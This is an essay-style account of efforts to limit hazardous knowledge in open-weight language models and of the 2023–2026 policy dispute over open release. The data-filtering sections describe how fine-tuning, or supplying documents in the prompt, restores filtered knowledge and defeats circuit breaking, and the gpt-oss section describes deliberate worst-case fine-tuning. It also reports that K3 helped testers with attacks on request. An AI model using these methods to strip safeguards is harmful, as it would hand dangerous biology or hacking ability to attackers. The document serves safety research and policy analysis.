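In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious alternative of keeping the hazardous material out of the model's training data. The idea came from Stella Biderman. EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and CoreWeave donated the chips used to develop the filter. *Deep Ignorance* first appeared in August 2025 and was revised in February 2026.

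The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 four-option questions. The questions cover biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself, so the researchers could be fairly open about their data and results. The full filter had two stages.

1. A simple program searched each document for about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model had collected from relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in.
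2. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted kind of biology. The researchers removed those above a threshold.

The first stage is fast but crude, and the second can identify harmless documents that the first flagged by mistake, such as a notice about covering coughs. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers used only the first stage and removed every document it flagged, about one in twelve. For the last part, which used higher-quality and more specialised text, they tried two versions of the filter. The "strong" version again used only the first stage and removed 9.36% of the documents, while the "weak" version used both stages and removed 4.96%.

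Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the same design as one of the Pythia models, and trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb that takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

operations, about half as many again as for GPT-J. The second stage of the filter added about 0.83%, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This is cheap for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. A developer who has already trained one would have to start again.

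The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The filtered models did little better than guessing when the researchers scored them on the words of the answers. In the lettered format, circuit breaking lowered the scores further than filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent loss of ability in other subjects, but *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, acknowledges that the strong filter caused small losses on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The weak filter largely avoided them.

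EleutherAI also explains why such a simple experiment came only in 2025. Pretraining costs too much for most academics, and the companies that can afford it keep the details private for fear of competitors and copyright suits. Companies could easily have done and published this research, but they didn't. Some had said that they filtered their data for safety, but none had described the method, the amount removed and the effect.

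### How much further training the models withstood

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material they had missed by fine-tuning them on the kind of scientific papers the test questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All the models' scores rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model afterwards. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores.

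The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Stephen Casper, who led the attacks on the models, as saying that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, since the scores did rise. O'Brien and colleagues are more careful and concede that the amount of training was not very large. As a share of the pretraining text it was

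(3.05 × 10⁸) / (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.055%

They also point out that anybody able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think the main obstacle is finding good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable for amateurs but much weaker for a government or a well-funded group. EleutherAI hopes only that filtering will hinder people who are short of data.

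In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100. They treated 305 million tokens as enough for a full recovery, which is not what EleutherAI reported, but even several times as much training would cost only a few hundred dollars. Any protection the filter gives therefore comes from the scarcity of suitable data and skill.

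### What a filtered model can still read

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for much of its missing knowledge, if the material is easy to find.

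Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering resisted attacks better than either method alone. But an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text got past every combination the researchers tried. EleutherAI suggests that companies that host their models could benefit from this weakness by training a filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a library of sensitive documents. Nobody can enforce that restriction on a downloaded model.

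Filtering also seems to do little to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for exact scientific facts because those facts come from a small number of documents. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on such facts, and a model may need some experience of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. They offer this explanation as speculation, though it fits the results so far.

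*Position* (2026) raises a different, political objection. It accuses alignment researchers of unintentionally building tools for censors, since the same filters can remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Anyone who alters a public dataset can also influence the models that other people unknowingly train on the altered data. Publishing the filter helps, because readers can check what a developer removed. EleutherAI could publish its filter because the filtered subject was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A list of terms for finding truly dangerous documents would help people who want to misuse them, so a developer might have to keep it secret. Outsiders would then have to trust that the developer had removed nothing else.

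### Filtering single words

Several later studies used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models can learn enough of it to measure. One was *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford. Radford had discussed GPT-2 with Connor Leahy in 2019, while at OpenAI. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a long article with two medical sentences could stay in the training text without those sentences.

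To identify medical tokens, Rathi and Radford took about 600 sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions mentioned medicine, and marked the words that activated them strongly. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little compute, and ran it over the full dataset. Sparse autoencoder features may change from one training run to the next, but they were evidently still useful for labelling.

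The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained with token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology but equally well in subjects further from medicine.

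Rathi and Radford also tried to teach their models to refuse medical questions, because a model that answers them with nonsense may not be safe. The token-filtered model refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and refused few ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. This may be a problem for Deep Ignorance, which filtered whole documents and did not train its models to follow instructions or refuse them.

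### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering leaves a developer with only an ignorant model, although a vaccine laboratory may need one that knows virology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models that could serve both purposes. They added small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. Simplified, part of each layer computes

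output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it is not. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so most of the special knowledge collects in the module. A developer could presumably publish the core and keep the modules for approved users.

At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, models with the modules removed closely resembled models trained on filtered data. The approach also took one training run instead of five. The removed subjects were about as hard to relearn as they were after filtering, but the test used only about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of the number O'Brien and colleagues used.

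### Training against a subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with an active step. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(retained text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη ∇L(medical text)

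Here η is the size of an ordinary step, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and c was usually 5. The model thus becomes worse at medicine while it learns everything else. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to predict them as well as an unfiltered model. The unlearning method started from the model trained on filtered documents.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Unlearning after pretraining | Suppression during pretraining |
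|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, relearning took about 20 times as long with suppression as with document filtering alone. The settings were slightly different at that size, which makes the trend a little harder to interpret. Performance in biology also suffered somewhat.

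Two million tokens is only about as much text as twenty novels, and filtering documents alone withstood roughly one. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, but the two studies measured different things. A model probably learns the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly, which improves its predictions, but takes longer to learn the facts needed for an exam. After a longer attack, the suppressed model was still behind the document-filtered one on medical questions, though it was by then level with the token-filtered one.

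### Protein models and public data

Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from words. Developers often publish the models' weights, and the usual safeguard is to filter the training data. Evo 2, the DNA model that Goodfire studied, was pretrained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained protein models with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and almost unchanged on others, and the difference grew with size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than $80 of computing. Pretraining it on 315 billion tokens had taken roughly

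6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹

operations, so the repair cost under half a percent as much.

O'Brien and colleagues' argument depended on suitable data being hard to find. It fails here because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Their tests measured skill with viral proteins, which falls short of the ability to cause harm. They published neither their models nor their fine-tuning code, whereas EleutherAI had released its models and invited people to attack them.

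### Larger models and hacking

All these results come from small models. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, while Z.AI has already published a model with a trillion, about 145 times as many. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering weakened larger models more, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. But larger models also learn faster. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original computing to undo the filter. For proteins, Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of the original training text needed to undo it rose with size, at least on one of their tests. It is therefore unclear whether a filter on a trillion-parameter model would be harder to undo than one on a small model, relative to the model's original training.

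This weakness was already plain at 6.9 billion parameters and probably gets worse in larger models, which are better at using documents they are given.

There is even less evidence on hacking. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects but tested how well a model predicted security research papers, not whether it could break into a computer. Hacking relies partly on facts about particular programs, which a filter might remove. It also relies on reading code, trying things and learning from errors, and a developer cannot filter those skills out of a model that is supposed to write software. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about why filtering works for biology, it will probably work less well for hacking.

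### What developers test before release

A developer can also assume that every safeguard will fail and measure how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examined whether a malicious user could fine-tune the larger model to the level that OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would greatly advance what open models could do in biology.

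To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained the hacking version on contests in which players break into practice systems. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's safety advisers accepted that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company released it.

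This is a more useful test than checking whether the published model refuses bad requests, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. The browser also covers the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering. But OpenAI was judging its own product with 2025 methods, while the weights will remain available to people with better ones. OpenAI's second question also has the same fault as Kilcher's defence of GPT-4chan, since it compares a release only with earlier open models. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss might have slightly raised the biological abilities of open models.

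*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists realistic tests of tampering as an unsolved problem, along with filtering, training that resists tampering, staged release and monitoring after release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models respond to warning signs at lower levels of ability than companies that host their own models, because open-weight developers will have few ways to intervene later. Their framework covers misuse and accidents but not the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, the risk that most worried EleutherAI's founders. Tse and colleagues left it out because they found no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it more likely.

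## The dispute over open release as open models neared the frontier, 2023–2026

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss estimated what malicious users could do with the model. Whether to publish a model also depends on whether those users already have other tools that are just as good. In 2021, EleutherAI's members had argued, based mostly on guesses, that one more model added hardly any danger. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 examined this added danger more thoroughly, while governments were starting to write rules for AI.

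### What an open model adds to existing risks

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

The second term includes everything people could already do with closed models, search engines and older software. The paper's 25 authors include Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI. They divide the analysis into six steps, and one of their examples is using AI to find software weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

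1. Identify the threat. The attackers here may be lone hackers, small groups or governments.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had automatic tools for finding weaknesses, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, protect it in several layers, and pay outsiders who report faults.
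4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this. The developer of a closed model can watch its users, but a criminal and a security engineer may ask for exactly the same thing.
5. Consider how easily defences could improve. Defenders can use language models too, for instance to make fuzzers test more of a program.
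6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that better models will not greatly favour attackers.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found the marginal risk low for cybersecurity but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already done so. It also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, six of which had left out or only partly completed some of the steps.

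The method is clearly better than arguing about whether open models are dangerous in general, but its conclusions go out of date. The low rating for hacking depended on the assumptions in the sixth step, which looked much weaker two years later, when models had become far better at hacking.

The result also depends on the starting point, as it did when Kilcher defended GPT-4chan by pointing to GPT-J. Suppose developers publish ten models in turn and compare each only with the one before. If H₀ is the expected harm before the first release and H₁₀ the harm after the last, the ten marginal risks add up to

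(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (H₁₀ − H₉) = H₁₀ − H₀

The risk added by each new model may look negligible even when the total is large, so an assessment should also compare a new model with what was available at a fixed date in the past. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, and leaves out the possibility of an AI system escaping human control.

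### The case for withholding the most capable models

A few months earlier, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that publishing software and AI models had so far done much more good than harm. But they expected that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because they could help people make biological weapons or attack power grids and other essential systems.

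Open-source software is often safer because anyone can find a fault and fix it. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would hold for very capable models. They noted the familiar problems that attackers can remove safeguards and that a release cannot be undone. They added that studying the weights may reveal ways to exploit the model, and that defenders may find a flaw without knowing how to repair it.

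They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, or giving the public a say in how companies develop AI. They wanted developers to test what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and governments to enforce such tests if the stakes were high enough. They partly admit that these alternatives require somebody to choose who gets access, which is a weakness because nobody would have chosen the people who started EleutherAI.

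The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither claims that the models of the time were catastrophically dangerous, and both expect the risks to change. They differ mainly over what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues judged Seger and colleagues' treatment of hacking incomplete, and said that incomplete studies do not show that open models have increased the risk. That is a good reason not to restrict a model similar to several already in circulation, but a poor reason to release one much more capable than any of them, because the missing evidence might arrive only after the harm, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

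### What lawmakers decided

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024. The agency also judged open weights by their marginal risk, and recommended against restricting them at that time. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

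In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used over 10²⁶ operations, more than 300 times as many as GPT-3. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause disasters, and to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. EleutherAI, Mozilla and Hugging Face objected in a joint letter to the legislature. EleutherAI had never trained a model near that size, but it relied on others to publish large models, and developers might keep their weights private for fear of being held responsible for what strangers did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

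Biderman's evidence to US senators in 2023 focused on researchers' need for access and computing power. That year EleutherAI also joined Hugging Face, GitHub, LAION and others in asking the European Union not to treat volunteers who share parts of an AI system online like companies that sell a finished product. The EU's AI Act of 2024 granted some of what they wanted. It exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing the technical documents it requires of other developers. Open-source developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, which is easy for a group that already publishes all its data.

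The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI's estimates show how poorly that number has aged. They put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, at only 5.8 × 10²⁴. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. The threshold would catch the weaker model and miss the stronger one. (The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to decide to do so.)

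### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026 the institute reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. It had earlier put the gap at three months and about 7 points.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier, so the best open model was roughly five months behind closed models. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model in the table to pass it, so it took more than eight months before anyone could download a model as good as GPT-5. This second gap is more relevant to safety. Both gaps are approximate because the scores' margins of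 error are several points wide.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

A general score is also a poor guide to any particular danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the open models are also much cheaper to run. AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare.

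### What a few months' head start is worth

Suppose that a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model. It lets only defenders use the model for h months, then releases it to customers. An open model with the same ability follows L months after that release, and defenders need P months to protect themselves. The time they have to spare is

h + L − P

If h is one month and a hospital network needs six months to repair its software, a lag of seven months leaves two months to spare. A lag of four months gives −1, which means attackers can download the ability a month before the hospitals finish their repairs. Attackers might get it sooner by misusing or stealing the closed model.

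For biology the numbers are much worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that defending a population against an engineered virus would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". If that means three years, then even a lag of seven months gives

1 + 7 − 36 = −28

A delay of this length can help people who fix software, but it does almost nothing when a defence takes years to build. In those cases, the only useful question is whether to publish the model at all.

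Such averages are hard to apply to actual cases. In early April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. With a lag of four to seven months from that announcement, an equally capable open model would appear between early August and early November.

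On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, which it did on 27 July. The newsletter *Moonshot's Red Queen* noted that the launch came three months and ten days after Anthropic's warning, and treated K3 as more or less the open equivalent of Mythos that people had worried about. This was understandable on general tests, as K3 came third on one widely used index, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

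The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability on 41 real weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and could not carry out the hardest stages of an attack. K3, the strongest open model, thus arrived slightly early but without the ability that people feared most. But it helped with attacks whenever the testers asked, so its safeguards would not have been an obstacle if it had been more capable.

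Estimates of K3's general lag also varied. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, put the gap at perhaps three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and more likely six.

### The ban that Washington considered

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Few people can run it at home, but many American companies could rent it cheaply from a hosting firm. That worried the US government for commercial, strategic and safety reasons.

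A White House official said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have, and had copied abilities from American models by distillation (training one model on another's answers). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan 2026, *White House*). Lambert thought distillation could explain only a small part of K3's performance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and newspapers reported that the government might ban or restrict Chinese open-weight models.

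Lambert quotes a report by the news site Axios that in 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its trade blacklist and had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models. The White House had considered allowing American companies to host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, asked the administration not to restrict the models, saying that a ban on downloads would not stop the models from spreading. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would cause "hundreds of companies to shut down immediately", according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. The same article cites a Politico report that senior officials discussed the subject that Monday but did not seriously consider an outright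 ban. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*.

The administration did not adopt a ban. The Justice Department's inquiry that autumn into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was about who would control the distribution of open models, not whether Americans could use them.

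### The industry letter of July 2026

Two days after the start-ups' letter, much larger companies published their own, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version, which Nvidia posted, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Those who signed after the first version included EleutherAI, Goodfire, Nous Research, Featherless AI and CoreWeave.

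The letter argues that open weights lower prices, increase competition and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But it says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". EleutherAI's members made a similar case in 2021, but the letter has the support of companies worth trillions of dollars.

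Many of those companies would profit from open models. Thorbecke, in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can charge for hosting them. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, since the company sells access to closed models.

The letter's safety argument is its weakest part. Access does help outside researchers find faults, as years of work on EleutherAI's models have shown. But the letter infers from this that wide access favours defenders, and whether it does depends on the danger. The claim may be true of software that a company can repair in a week, though the letter gives no reason to believe it about biological viruses.

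### Anthropic's absence

Anthropic was the only leading American AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics suspected it of wanting open-weights models banned to protect its business. On 27 July Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

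He gave two reasons why a ban on published models would not help. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. The ban would not cover such a government's most dangerous model, which it might never publish. His second fear was that people would use AI for hacking or biological attacks, or that models would not do what their developers intend. He thought open weights could make this worse, but that criminals would ignore a rule aimed at American businesses.

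He wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control but not about defence. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he wanted tests to settle the matter before release.

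The demand for tests is sensible and would apply to Anthropic's own products. In practice, it would be harder on open models, because they cannot be recalled if a test misses a danger. They would need a wider margin of safety, as Tse and colleagues recommend, and a strict test might then stop open releases even if no law mentioned them. Amodei's other two proposals would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, though that does not make the proposals wrong.

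Anthropic had recently made its own argument from marginal risk. When an American export order led it to switch off two of its models worldwide in June 2026, the company called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability in question. The Next Web noted that the letter made the same argument, since in both cases a restriction would take a tool away from people who obey the rules while leaving it available elsewhere.

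### Do open models speed AI up or slow it down?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration before joining OpenAI, argued in a post on X, copied by onusoz (2026), that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist". He reasoned that if people can get a nearly equal model for the price of running it, frontier companies earn less and investors give them less money to build the next model. He thought a world dominated by open models would probably result in "full AI communism", in which the state pays for AI and provides it as a public service. China's leaders do describe AI as something close to such a service.

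He also predicted that the Trump administration would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Government agencies could issue vague warnings, for example about hidden back doors, until banks and other regulated firms stayed away. "It needn't be that well justified", he added. His forecast was also a good deal of advice, and the advice was bad for safety. If agencies issue warnings they don't believe, people will have less reason to listen when a model really is dangerous.

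Ball was fairly relaxed about safety. He expected models like K3 to add a little danger, "but not so much more that you'll really notice", but said later models would be capable enough for people to notice. A long series of small marginal risks can therefore become a noticeable one, and he did not suggest where to stop.

Lambert, whose newsletter business signed the industry letter, agreed that open models would slow the frontier companies down. He welcomed this because society would have more time to adapt and no single company would have so much control. If he and Ball are right, open models slow the race that EleutherAI's critics feared they would speed up. But the effect on investment is hard to measure, and other developers also learn from open models how to build better ones.

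Lambert did not want everything published at once. He called it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones caught up, and thought that publishing a model as far ahead as Mythos had been in April would carry serious risks. His position was close to the limit that Connor Leahy set in 2022, which would have allowed the release of Kimi K3. But such a limit moves with the frontier, so it would eventually permit the release of any model, however dangerous, if somebody had built a better one.

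### Fully open models and a ban on superintelligence

Biderman's position has changed less than Leahy's. She still wants researchers to be able to study models in full, and in a paper with Kapoor and others she argues that this often requires the training data as well as the weights. She has also given misuse more weight than it received in the 2021 essay, since EleutherAI's work on filtering dangerous biology out of training data was her idea. Her approach to the risks of open models is largely to make the models themselves less dangerous.

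The dispute over K3 was almost entirely about weights, which advocates of fully open models also criticise. Moonshot did not publish everything needed to reproduce the model, so outsiders could not properly check the claims about distillation. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, cites the Allen Institute's Olmo as the leading fully open family, but most Olmo models are much smaller than K3. The industry letter asks for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which EleutherAI has been making since 2020, but it does not ask signatories to publish their training data.

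Leahy and ControlAI see the main danger in building a superintelligence at all, whoever holds the weights. The narrowing gap between open and closed models strengthens their case in one respect, because if open models follow within months, a careful company can keep a dangerous ability under control only briefly. The safest time to intervene is then before anyone trains the model. The bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would intervene at that stage by prohibiting superintelligence, whether open or closed.

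Leahy's proposed international ban relies on inspectors keeping track of advanced chips, and K3 suggests this may be hard. If the White House was right about Moonshot's chips, the company had already evaded the existing controls on them and trained one of the world's best models. Leahy could reply that those controls were American rules that China had no wish to enforce, whereas a treaty would have China's agreement, though nobody has yet obtained it.
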